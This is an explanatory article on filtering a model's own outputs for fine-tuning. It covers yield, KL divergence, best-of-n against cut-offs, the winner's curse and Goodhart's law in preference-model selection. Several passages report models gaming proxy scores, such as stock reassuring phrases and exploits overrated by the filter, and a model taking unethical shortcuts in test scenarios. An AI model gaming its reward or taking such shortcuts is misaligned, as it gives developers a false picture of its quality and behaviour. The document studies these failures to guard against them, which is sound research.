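# How strict to be when filtering a model's own outputs for training

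## Training a model on its own filtered outputs

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to probabilities it computes. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. Then they fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the answers they want. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, only makes the example answers more probable.

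Examples written or labelled by people are expensive. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), which trained a model to assess answers about images, estimated that human annotation for an equivalent dataset would cost $500,000 to $1 million. The model generated its own training data, so the pipeline needed about 400 hours of GPU time instead.

A model's own outputs vary in quality, so developers usually filter them before training, scoring or testing each one to decide whether it enters the training set. Training without a filter can make the model worse. *daVinci-Agency* (2026), which deals with long tasks of many steps, compared two versions of the model GLM-4.6, one fine-tuned on 1,181 unfiltered task records and the other on the same number of filtered ones. The original model averaged 0.405 across a set of benchmarks. The average fell to 0.205 after training on unfiltered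 records and rose to 0.421 after training on filtered ones. The filter mostly prevented harm, since the filtered version gained only 0.016 over the original model. This is one model and one small dataset, but the result explains why almost no developers skip filtering.

### The loop

Developers call the method rejection sampling, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The name comes from statistics, where a researcher who cannot sample from a complicated distribution samples from a simpler one and rejects the draws that do not fit. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter, describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented techniques in its area. The steps themselves are simple:

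1. The developer picks a set of prompts, often the same ones as in an earlier stage of fine-tuning.
2. The current model answers each prompt several times. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary.
3. The filter scores every answer.
4. The developer keeps the answers that score well enough and discards the rest.
5. The model trains on the kept answers, exactly as it would on answers written by people.

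Some developers stop there. Others let the improved model generate a fresh pool of candidates and go round again.

In step 4, the developer can either keep the best answer to each prompt or pool all the answers and keep those with the highest scores, whichever prompts they answer. Lambert gives a toy example with five prompts and four answers to each, in which both methods keep five answers. The first method keeps one answer per prompt, while the second keeps two answers to one prompt and none to another, because that prompt's best answer scored only 0.6.

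Best-of-n means generating n answers to a prompt and keeping the one that scores highest. A company can use it without any training by showing the user only the highest-scoring answer, which takes extra computing power but leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning on the selected answers trains the model to produce answers like the ones the filter selects, including those it selects by mistake.

Lambert also suggests an easy check, which is to train a second model on the same number of answers, picked at random from the same pool. If the model trained on the filtered answers does no better, the filter isn't helping on those prompts.

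### A running example

Suppose a company wants its assistant to follow a written list of principles, such as refusing to help with serious harm and explaining its refusals. It has 10,000 prompts that tend to draw bad answers. For each prompt, the model writes an answer and then 16 separate rewrites of it, each meant to fit the principles better, for a total of 160,000 rewrites. A preference model, trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to score the better one higher, then scores all the rewrites, and the company decides how many to train on.

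Sixteen outputs per prompt is a realistic number. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, gives the usual range as 10 to 30. The rewriting is realistic too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built a dataset of advice on ethical dilemmas. In the last step, its model Claude rewrote each response to fit the company's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should behave. The trained model misbehaved in 19% of test scenarios without that step and about 1% with it.

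The main setting the company controls is the filter's strictness. A stricter filter accepts a smaller share of the candidate rewrites. This share is called the yield, and its inverse is the number of rewrites the company must generate for each one it keeps.

| Rule | Rewrites kept | Yield | Generated per rewrite kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half of the pool | 80,000 | 50% | 2 |
| Top quarter of the pool | 40,000 | 25% | 4 |
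| Best of 16 for each prompt | 10,000 | 6.25% | 16 |
| Top 1% of the pool | 1,600 | 1% | 100 |
| Top 0.1% of the pool | 160 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

At the 1% setting, at least 8,400 of the 10,000 prompts contribute no examples. To get back to 10,000 examples without loosening the filter, the company would have to generate a million rewrites.

Published yields vary a lot with the task. *CRAFT* (2026), which trained a model to write and run data-analysis code, kept 15,100 of more than 100,000 generated attempts, or roughly 15%. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* had no answer key for choosing its filtering threshold. It drew 16 answers to each question and kept the question only if enough of the answers agreed. Requiring 3 matching answers let in less reliable majorities, and requiring 8 left too little data. Final performance was similar at 3 and 5, so the project chose 5, which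 needed fewer examples.

The closest published match to the running example shows how much the filter alone can shape a model. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution into 329 separately scored criteria and used 89 of them. They ranked the candidate answers to each prompt by a weighted sum of the scores and used the top answer for supervised fine-tuning. They then changed some of the weights but kept the prompts, candidates and training procedure fixed, so only the choice of answers could differ. When they raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument, all three models moved towards conservative positions, even on topics absent from the training data. When they raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the models became more helpful but also more harmful.

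### Three kinds of filter

A reward model, also called a preference model, scores each output on a continuous scale, so the developer can put the cut-off anywhere. It suits qualities that nobody can write a test for, such as tact, but its scores are only as reliable as the comparisons it was trained on.

A verifier returns pass or fail, or sometimes the share of tests passed. The verifier in *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) is a program that checks a completion's final answer against the known correct one. For code, the verifier may run the program. The first gate in *CRAFT* rejects any program that fails to run, and the next rejects results that are empty or lack the requested figures. A developer can make a verifier stricter by adding tests or by requiring completions to pass a larger share of them.

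The remaining option is to use a general-purpose language model as a judge, which reads the output and gives a verdict according to written instructions. Judges can handle cases that a simple program can't. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model built for step-by-step reasoning, the company DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples by rejection sampling. For some of them, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, received the correct answer and judged whether the candidate's answer matched it.

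Developers often combine several filters. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the report on a model for robots and other physical-world tasks, describes one such combination. The model generated four chains of reasoning per query, and each chain's final answer had to reach a score threshold that depended on the type of task. A language model then checked the reasoning and rejected chains that were incoherent, repetitive or full of shortcuts. To guard against lucky guesses, the filter also favoured queries on which the surviving chains agreed. About a million examples passed the filter. The developers ran this process once and trained a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on the results, rather than the model that had generated them, whose outputs had become narrow.

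### A short history

The modern form of the loop dates from *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *STaR* had a model write out its reasoning on arithmetic, commonsense and school mathematics questions, kept only the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle until performance levelled off. The model learned nothing from questions it always got wrong, so *STaR* added a second pass in which the model saw the correct answer and reasoned backwards to it. The resulting model scored 72.5% on a commonsense test, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger.

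Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) published *Constitutional AI*, the source of the rewriting half of the running example. They had a model answer 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then criticise and revise each answer four times, following written principles. In this supervised stage, they fine-tuned on the revisions from every step without filtering them, and used preference models only to measure how much the answers had improved.

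Two 2023 papers applied the loop to mathematics and commercial chatbots. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 solutions per question, removed wrong answers and near-duplicates, and raised the accuracy of a small model, LLaMA-7B, from 35.9% to 41.7% on school mathematics problems. Pooling solutions from several models raised its accuracy to 49.3%. The largest model they tried, which gave mostly correct solutions with little variety, did not improve. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier generation of its models, describes the loop with a reward model as the filter. The developers trained the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and repeated this over several versions. The third version got worse at composing rhymes, so they brought back top-scoring samples from earlier versions.

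### Goodhart's law without reinforcement learning

All these filters share the weakness that they produce only a proxy score, a number that estimates true quality. True quality is how good an output is by the developers' own standard. For instance, a correct final answer is a proxy for sound reasoning, but a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues openly made the reasonable assumption that reasoning that ends in a correct answer is better on average.

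Kutasov and colleagues tried to stop Claude from taking unethical shortcuts in fictional scenarios. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts, all checked by a judge model to make sure that the assistant had declined the shortcut, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Filtering by a preference model's score worked even less well, probably because the score was a poor guide to good behaviour in this setting. They got much better results by changing the instructions used to generate the transcripts so that more of the responses reasoned about ethics, and the best version reduced the rate to about 3%. Both sets of transcripts had passed the same test, so the test did not measure most of what made an example useful for training.

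The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart put forward the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy.

In AI, Goodhart's law comes up mostly in reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that its outputs score higher. Bai and colleagues saw it in the later, reinforcement-learning stage of their work. Models trained for too long began to include stock phrases in their answers to most harmful prompts, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

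Filtering involves no such adjustment, but it still makes the score a target because the score decides what stays in the training set. Suppose that one in ten rewrites in the running example ends with a comforting stock phrase, and that the preference model overrates the phrase so much that it scores any rewrite with it above any rewrite without it. If the company trains on rewrites picked at random, 10% of its examples contain the phrase. If it keeps the best of 4, the share rises to 34%, the chance that at least one of the four has the phrase. With the best of 16, it is 81%. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to use the phrase more often. Real errors are rarely this large, but smaller ones also tend to increase the share of overrated outputs.

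Preference models may also be least reliable at the high scores that a strict filter selects, such as the top 1% of a pool. Bai and colleagues warn that the scores become less well calibrated at high values.

Meta's developers took the risk seriously even though their first few versions used rejection sampling and no reinforcement learning. *Llama 2* cites Goodhart's law and describes a second, more general reward model that they used to check the first. They saw no divergence between their measure and human preferences, and guessed that the repeated updates might be helping. Their reward model may still have inflated the results, since the model's lead over ChatGPT was larger under that reward model than under GPT-4's judgments. Even so, the latest version won more than 60% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4.

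Filtering has one protection that reinforcement learning lacks. Within a round, it can only select from outputs the current model has already produced, so an absurd answer that the preference model would wrongly score highly does no harm unless it appears among the 16 candidates. Generating more candidates or running more rounds weakens this protection.

The company with 160,000 rewrites therefore has no obviously safe setting. A loose filter trains the model on mediocre rewrites, while a strict one leaves fewer examples from fewer prompts, and a larger share of those examples passed because of the preference model's mistakes. The company needs to find the strictness that produces the best trained model.

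## How thresholds and best-of-n create selection pressure

The company with 160,000 rewrites could keep one in sixteen by taking the best of the 16 rewrites for each prompt, or by setting a cut-off score that only the top sixteenth of all rewrites reach. Both rules leave 10,000 examples, but the cut-off applies more selection pressure. To compare them, the company needs to know how far each rule moves the training examples from what the model normally writes.

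### KL divergence

The usual measure of selection pressure is KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which here compares the probability distribution of the selected outputs with the model's original distribution. For each output, the calculation takes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after selection to its original probability. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each output by its probability after selection. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

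Suppose a model gives only two answers to a prompt, each half the time, and the filter prefers one of them. The company draws two answers and keeps the preferred one if it appears. The other answer is kept only if both draws produce it, so its probability falls from 50% to 25%, and the preferred answer's rises to 75%. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original, which would be zero if selection changed nothing, is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13 nats.

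OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post on the mathematics of best-of-n, uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization a selection rule applies. This measure doesn't distinguish better outputs from worse ones, so a filter that always kept the worst of 16 rewrites would score the same as one that always kept the best.

### The two formulas

A cut-off is the easier case. Suppose it keeps the top share q of a continuous score. The outputs above the cut-off had a total probability of q before selection and have a total of 1 afterwards. The rule treats them all alike, so each becomes 1/q times as probable. Every surviving output therefore has the same logarithm, log(1/q), and so does the average:

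KL = log(1/q)

For the top sixteenth, this is log 16, or 2.77 nats. Each halving of the yield adds another 0.69 nats.

The same formula applies to a verifier, but q is then the pass rate, which the developer can't choose freely. If the model passes a test on 90% of its attempts at one prompt and 1% at another, the selection pressure is 0.11 nats on the first prompt and 4.61 nats on the second.

In best-of-n, an output's chance of being selected depends on its percentile u, the share of the model's outputs for that prompt that score lower. It wins only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, so selection makes the output n × u^(n−1) times as probable. The same ratio appears in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). With n = 16, the best output becomes 16 times as probable, an output at the 94th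 percentile about 6 times, and the median output about 0.0005 times.

The logarithm of the ratio is log n + (n−1) log u. Among the winners, log u averages −1/n, which gives:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or 1.84 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had used for years as if it were always exact, is only an upper bound. For the model with two answers, the formula gives 0.19 nats at n = 2, while the true divergence is 0.13. As n grows, the formula rises without limit, but the true divergence never passes log 2, or 0.69 nats, because the model can't do more than give the preferred answer every time.

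Mroueh (2024) showed in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs share a score. Real models have finitely many outputs, but the resulting error is usually tiny. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely output. For n = 16, the error is below 0.0005 nats if no single rewrite has a probability above one in a million, which is nearly always true when rewrites are several sentences long. Short factual answers often don't meet that condition, and for the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well off at n = 20. Ties also lower the true figure below the formula's. A judge that marks out of five will often give several of the 16 rewrites the same top mark, and the rule then picks among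 them arbitrarily.

### Why one in sixteen is not always the same pressure

Best-of-16 keeps the best rewrite from each batch of 16. OpenAI calls it roughly correct to think of this as keeping the top sixteenth of what the model could write for that prompt, but the difference is large enough to matter. In 36% of batches, no rewrite reaches the top sixteenth, so a cut-off at that level would keep nothing, while best-of-16 still keeps one. In 26% of batches, two or more rewrites reach it, and best-of-16 discards all but one of the rewrites that a cut-off would keep.

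The average percentile of kept rewrites is therefore 16/17, or 0.941, under best-of-16 and 0.969 under the cut-off. This average is also the win rate, the chance that a kept rewrite outscores a fresh one picked at random. If scores follow a normal distribution, the kept rewrites average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean under best-of-16 and 1.97 under the cut-off.

A developer can also keep the best k of n. Larger batches vary less in quality, so with the yield fixed at one in sixteen, the rule gets closer to a cut-off as the batches grow:

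| Rule, applied to one prompt | KL (nats) | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 of 16 | 1.84 | 0.941 |
| Best 2 of 32 | 2.11 | 0.955 |
| Best 4 of 64 | 2.31 | 0.962 |
| Cut-off at the top sixteenth | 2.77 | 0.969 |

A looser cut-off, at the top 11.8%, matches best-of-16's mean percentile of 0.941. It needs 8.5 rewrites for each one it keeps instead of 16, but it moves the distribution by 2.14 nats instead of 1.84. Beirami and colleagues found the same tradeoff in general. Best-of-n achieves a higher win rate for a given KL divergence, while generating answers until one passes a threshold raises scores more for a given amount of computing.

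Best-of-n has this advantage because it favours outputs gradually. A cut-off multiplies the probability of a rewrite that barely passes by the same factor as that of the best one, and removes a rewrite that barely fails altogether. (A variant, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), makes the choice among the n candidates partly random, which gives finer control over the balance between KL and score.)

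KL divergence works well for comparing settings of one rule but is less reliable for comparing different rules. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warn against using it to compare different optimization methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they point out that a model can change in ways that add KL without affecting the score. Best-of-n and a cut-off are much more alike, since both only reweight outputs by rank. Even so, at an equal 1.84 nats, the kept rewrites average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean under best-of-16 and 1.52 under a cut-off. A developer comparing the two should look at the average score as well as the KL.

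### Diminishing returns and rising costs

Stricter settings raise the average score by less and less. The figures below assume normally distributed scores, measured in standard deviations above the mean, and a target of 10,000 training examples.

| Generated per example kept | Total generated | KL, best-of-n | KL, cut-off | Mean score, best-of-n | Mean score, cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
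| 4 | 40,000 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 1.03 | 1.27 |
| 16 | 160,000 | 1.84 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 1 million | 3.62 | 4.61 | 2.51 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 5.91 | 6.91 | 3.24 | 3.37 |

Under best-of-n, going from 16 rewrites per example to 100 adds 0.74 standard deviations to the average score. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73 but takes 9 million more rewrites in total. The expected highest score among n draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), which is too high for small n (it gives 2.35 for n = 16) but describes the slow growth well. The number of rewrites needed rises in proportion to n, or to 1/q for a cut-off.

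A better selection rule can't avoid this. Mroueh proved that, for any method of selection or training, the average score can rise by at most √(2σ² × KL), where σ measures the spread of the original scores, so doubling the largest possible gain takes four times the KL. The proof assumes that extreme scores are no more common than in a normal distribution, and the limit is looser if the filter gives a few outputs extremely high scores. At the KL of best-of-16, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-16 already gains 1.77. These gains are in the proxy score, and true quality may rise by less.

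Very strong selection soon becomes impractical. Gao and colleagues put best-of-1,000 at about 6 nats, and they needed n = 60,000 to reach 10 nats. Drawing that many samples was feasible for an experiment on how scores behave, but it would be far too wasteful for making training data.

Even at ordinary settings, discarded outputs use computing that could have gone elsewhere. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) measured this in reinforcement learning with a fixed budget of generated tokens. A method that generated groups of answers and then discarded some of them lost 1.8 points, because the discarded groups counted towards the budget. Choosing better prompts before generating anything gained 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, with no significant gain on the other four. The tradeoff is different when fine-tuning on filtered outputs, because developers can generate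 a pool once and reuse it, but avoiding a bad candidate still takes less computing than generating and rejecting it.

### Selecting within each prompt or across the whole pool

So far, we have assumed that a score means the same thing across the whole pool. This is harmless with a single prompt, where, as Lambert notes, taking the best answer to that prompt is the same as taking the best answer overall. With 10,000 prompts, a single cut-off compares a rewrite about medicine with a rewrite about tax law, which most preference models have never learned to do.

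The standard way to train a reward model uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability that people prefer one to the other. If two answers to a prompt score 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. The prediction is the same if they score 7 and 6. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that adding the same constant to every answer's score for a prompt changes none of the predictions. Training on pairs of answers to the same prompt therefore leaves each prompt's general level of scores undetermined. That level affects which answers pass a cut-off pooled across prompts, but it doesn't affect best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

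Suppose that half of the company's prompts concern medicine and half concern law. The rewrites are equally good, but the preference model scores the medical ones one standard deviation higher. Best-of-16 still takes half of its examples from each subject, while a pooled cut-off at the top sixteenth takes 89% of them from medicine. Under that cut-off, about 81% of the legal prompts contribute nothing, compared with 15% of the medical ones. The imbalance grows as the cut-off gets stricter, with medicine's share rising from 69% when the company keeps the top half of the pool to 95% when it keeps the top 1%.

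The pooled cut-off still has a KL divergence of 2.77 nats, but part of the selection pressure now changes the mix of prompts. That accounts for 0.35 nats, and choosing better-scoring rewrites within the prompts accounts for the other 2.42.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) considered both rules in *RAFT*, an early method for fine-tuning on top-ranked outputs. They called score comparisons across prompts meaningless for this kind of reward model and mainly ranked answers within each prompt. They also tested the method with inaccurate scores. For a random fifth of prompts, they shifted the scores of all the answers by a shared amount and added random noise. Training on the best of 32 answers still worked well. A shared shift can't affect a ranking within a prompt, so the test mostly shows that the method tolerated the noise.

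*Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024) found that filtering by rank worked better than filtering by a fixed score threshold in reinforcement learning. According to the paper, other filters may work better for other tasks and reward models.

Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) noticed in *CoT-Self-Instruct* that applying one score threshold to all model-written prompts shifted the mix of topics, because each category of prompt had its own distribution of scores. They had sorted human-written example prompts into eight categories, such as storytelling and programming, then shown the model two examples from one category and asked for a new prompt like them. To score each new prompt, they generated several responses to it, scored those with a reward model, and used the lowest score. An earlier version of this filter, Rejecting Instruction Preferences, applied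 a single threshold to all prompts.

They changed the rule so that each prompt was compared only with others written from the same pair of examples. The model wrote 32 new prompts from each of 5,000 pairs, and they kept the highest-scoring one from each pair. This best-of-32 rule kept about 3% of the 160,000 candidates. Because every pair contributes one prompt, the filter can't favour one category over another. A model trained on the filtered prompts averaged 54.7 on two tests of following instructions, compared with 53.9 without filtering. It scored higher on one test and slightly lower on the other. The average gain is small, and it is measured against no filtering rather than against the single threshold.

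Fixed thresholds are still in use. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which trains models on real users' conversations, keeps a pair of chosen and rejected responses only if the rejected one scores at least −1 and the chosen one scores no more than 1 point higher. A shift in the general level of a prompt's scores can change which pairs meet the −1 minimum, but it doesn't affect the limit on the gap, because the shift cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

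Pooled selection has the advantage that it can drop a prompt whose 16 rewrites are all bad, while best-of-16 has to keep one of them. Dong and colleagues accept that pooling gets more from the same number of samples when scores are comparable across prompts. But it is hard to tell a prompt with bad answers from one that the model merely scores low, or from a hard prompt whose answers are worth keeping.

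The company could subtract a separate offset from each prompt's scores before pooling them. *Poolwise* (2026), which evaluates reward models for selection across prompts, checked on 378 prompts that this leaves the order of answers within every prompt unchanged. But if the offset is each prompt's average score, subtracting it also erases any real difference in quality between prompts, and with it most of the reason for pooling. A more thorough solution would be to train the preference model on comparisons between answers to different prompts, which would make scores comparable across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows this, and argues that such comparisons can even make the labels more accurate, since answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. Until the company has such a model, selecting within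 each prompt is safer.

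## Why harder selection picks up more of the filter's errors

The gains calculated so far from stricter filtering are in proxy score. How much true quality improves as well depends on how the preference model's errors are distributed.

### True quality plus error

The simplest model treats each score S as the sum of a rewrite's true quality X and an error Z, which is positive when the preference model overrates the rewrite:

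S = X + Z

Assume that quality and error both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Assume also that they are independent, so the preference model is as likely to overrate a bad rewrite as a good one. Gao and colleagues use this model to explain part of what they saw in their experiments. The expected true quality of a rewrite with score s is:

E[X | S = s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

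The fraction is the slope in a linear regression of quality on score. When two variables are jointly normal, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Here the predictor is the score, which has variance Var(X) + Var(Z). The covariance of quality and score is Var(X), because the error is independent of quality. The fraction is therefore the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality.

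If both standard deviations are 1, the fraction is one half. When the company keeps the top 10% of rewrites, their scores average 2.48, but their true quality averages only 1.24. The preference model's errors therefore raise the kept rewrites' scores by 1.24 on average, even though those errors average zero across the whole pool.

Keeping only the top 1% instead of the top 10% raises the average score by 1.29, to 3.77, but raises true quality by only half as much, to 1.88. The company also has to generate ten times as many rewrites for each one it keeps.

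In this model, a stricter filter never lowers the average true quality of the selected rewrites. Quality rises with score on average, though by less than the score does, so being too strict only wastes computing. A more accurate preference model can improve quality more than a stricter cut-off. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the fraction would be one fifth and the top 1% would have an average quality of 1.19. The top 10% chosen by the more accurate preference model have a higher average quality than that, and selecting the same number of rewrites takes a tenth as many candidates.

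### The winner's curse

Economists call this kind of disappointment the winner's curse. In 1971, three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield used the idea to explain why oil companies had earned poor returns on offshore drilling leases. All the bidders were estimating the value of the same oil field, and the highest bid tended to come from the company that had overestimated it most. The winner therefore tended to overpay, even if the estimates were right on average.

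Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n rewrites, and the winner's score overstates its true quality by more as n grows. When true quality and the filter's error both have a standard deviation of 1, the average overstatement is 0.40 at best-of-2, 1.25 at best-of-16 and 1.77 at best-of-100.

An oil company that wins an auction pays what it bid, so it can lose money by winning. The AI company, by contrast, pays only to generate and score the rewrites, so under the simple model it gets less than it hoped for but is never worse off than with a random choice. It can correct the inflated scores by halving them all, much as an experienced bidder lowers its bid. The halved scores are unbiased forecasts of quality, but the filter still picks the same rewrites because their ranking hasn't changed. The correction would change the selection only if the preference model were less accurate on some rewrites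 than on others. If its errors were larger on long rewrites, for example, their scores should shrink more.

The curse also affects how the company should check its results. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), which is about choosing rules for decisions such as who gets which treatment, warns that optimizing against even a very accurate model can exploit its prediction errors. It recommends evaluating the chosen rule on outcomes that were not used to choose it. For the company, that means judging the kept rewrites with fresh ratings instead of the scores used to select them.

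Fresh data may not be enough if the new judge makes the same errors as the old one. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate on the available data and the analysts properly hold back separate data for evaluation. The model fits a straight line through the results and predicts a large benefit for its top-rated treatment, which lies where there are few observations. The real benefit is zero. A second preference model trained on similar comparisons could likewise confirm the first one's mistakes.

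### What makes quality fall

Gao and colleagues saw true quality rise and then fall as they selected harder, which the normal model can't explain. They concluded that either the errors broke the model's assumptions or something else caused the pattern. For quality to fall, the highest-scoring outputs must be worse than those scoring just below them.

Suppose that a rewrite's true quality equals its percentile u in the preference model's ranking, so the median rewrite is worth 0.5, except that the top 5% are worthless exploits. They might be rewrites that offer warm reassurance and nothing else. Best-of-n makes a rewrite at percentile u n × u^(n−1) times as probable, so the average true quality is the integral of u × n × u^(n−1) from 0 to 0.95. The exploits contribute nothing. The result is:

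Average true quality = n/(n+1) × 0.95^(n+1)

Without the exploits, the average would be n/(n+1), which rises more and more slowly towards 1. The other factor shrinks by 5% with each extra draw. At first, each extra draw raises n/(n+1) by more than 5%, but the increase soon becomes too small to make up for the shrinking factor.

For a cut-off that keeps the top share q (at least 5%), the average is 1 − q/2 − 0.04875/q. The first two terms give the average percentile of the kept rewrites, and the last term subtracts the value that the exploits appear to have but don't.

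| Generated per rewrite kept | True quality, best-of-n | Exploits, best-of-n | True quality, cut-off | Exploits, cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 5% | 0.45 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 10% | 0.65 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.62 | 19% | 0.68 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.56 | 34% | 0.55 | 40% |
| 16 | 0.39 | 56% | 0.19 | 80% |

Best-of-n peaks at n = 4, with an average quality of 0.619. By n = 16 the average quality has fallen to 0.39, which is worse than picking rewrites at random. The cut-off does best when it keeps the top 31%, with an average quality of 0.688, and becomes worse than random selection when it keeps less than about 10%.

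The cut-off reaches a higher peak because it gives all the survivors equal weight, while best-of-n favours the top of the ranking, where the exploits are. At strict settings the cut-off does more damage than best-of-n, because it keeps every exploit while discarding more and more of the good rewrites.

The preference model in this example correctly orders about 90% of randomly chosen pairs of rewrites, and it goes wrong only when an exploit is involved. The preference model in the normal example manages only 75%, yet strict selection never backfires there. Accuracy on random pairs, which developers commonly use to grade preference models, is therefore not enough to show how strict a filter can safely be.

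When exploits are rarer, the filter can be stricter, but not in proportion. If one rewrite in 1,000 is an exploit, best-of-n peaks at about n = 31. Exploits are now 50 times as rare, but the best n is only about eight times as large, because at high n each extra draw adds so little quality that even a small added risk of selecting an exploit outweighs the gain.

The same calculation works for any relationship between score and quality. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) write the average true quality under best-of-n as a weighted average of the quality at each score percentile. If quality never falls as the score rises, best-of-n can't get worse as n grows. They also show that a flaw confined to the top share δ of outputs has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. At n = 4, a flaw in the top 0.1% can lower average quality by at most 0.4% of its full range, so a company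 that tested only small values of n would be unlikely to notice it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning in *Chasing the Tail*. They assumed that the proxy score depends only on true quality and worked out what would happen if it ranked the best outputs in reverse order. The trained model looked acceptable under weak optimization and got much worse under strong optimization. When the proxy instead ranked only the top 10% correctly and scored the rest wrongly, the model came close to the best achievable result under moderate optimization. Reversing the best outputs is a milder flaw than the one in the exploit example, because a reversed top 5% still contains only good outputs. The company loses some quality if its preference model doesn't separate excellent rewrites from very good ones, but if worthless rewrites are mixed in with them,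 filtering can be worse than not filtering at all.

### Why the largest errors matter

The exploit example assumes a flaw. Several theorems show that whether errors would produce such a flaw depends mainly on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half of the rewrites have a quality of 1 and half have a quality of 0, and the preference model gives one of them a score of 10. It has overrated either a good rewrite by 9 or a bad one by 10. If its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the rewrite is almost certainly good. If its errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the ratio is only 2.7, however high the score. The rewrite then has a 73% chance of being good, and a stricter filter doesn't raise that chance.

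Large errors are much more common under a power law. If the probability density falls with the fourth power of the error's size, an error of 9 is 1.5 times as likely as an error of 10, so a rewrite that scores 10 has a 60% chance of being good. For a rewrite that scores 100, the chance is only 51%, because a score that high requires an enormous error whether the rewrite is good or bad.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a filter that keeps only the top share of outputs by score. They track the average quality of the kept outputs and the correlation between score and quality among them. Their main results assume that error is independent of quality:

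| True quality | Error | What happens as the filter gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Quality levels off and the correlation becomes zero |
| Normal | Normal | Quality keeps rising while the correlation slowly fades |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Quality rises, then falls back to the unfiltered average; the correlation turns negative |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Quality keeps rising and the correlation approaches 1 |

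They call it weak Goodhart when the correlation disappears, because further selection is then useless, and strong Goodhart when it turns negative, because further selection is then harmful. These definitions fit poorly when quality and error are normally distributed. In the example with both standard deviations at 1, the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.71 across the whole pool to 0.38 within the top 10% and 0.30 within the top 1%, yet average quality rises throughout. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign Goodhart in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If a company saw the correlation fading among its kept rewrites, that alone wouldn't show that its filter was too strict.

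El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb for how much to keep. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.9, they warn against keeping less than about the top half, and safely keeping the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is meant for errors with thick tails, such as power laws. It would rule out any filtering in the normal example, even though the top 1% there is much better than the top 10%.

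*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is mainly about reinforcement learning, where developers often penalize the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty is unreliable when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution. The model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true quality, by occasionally producing outputs with enormous errors.

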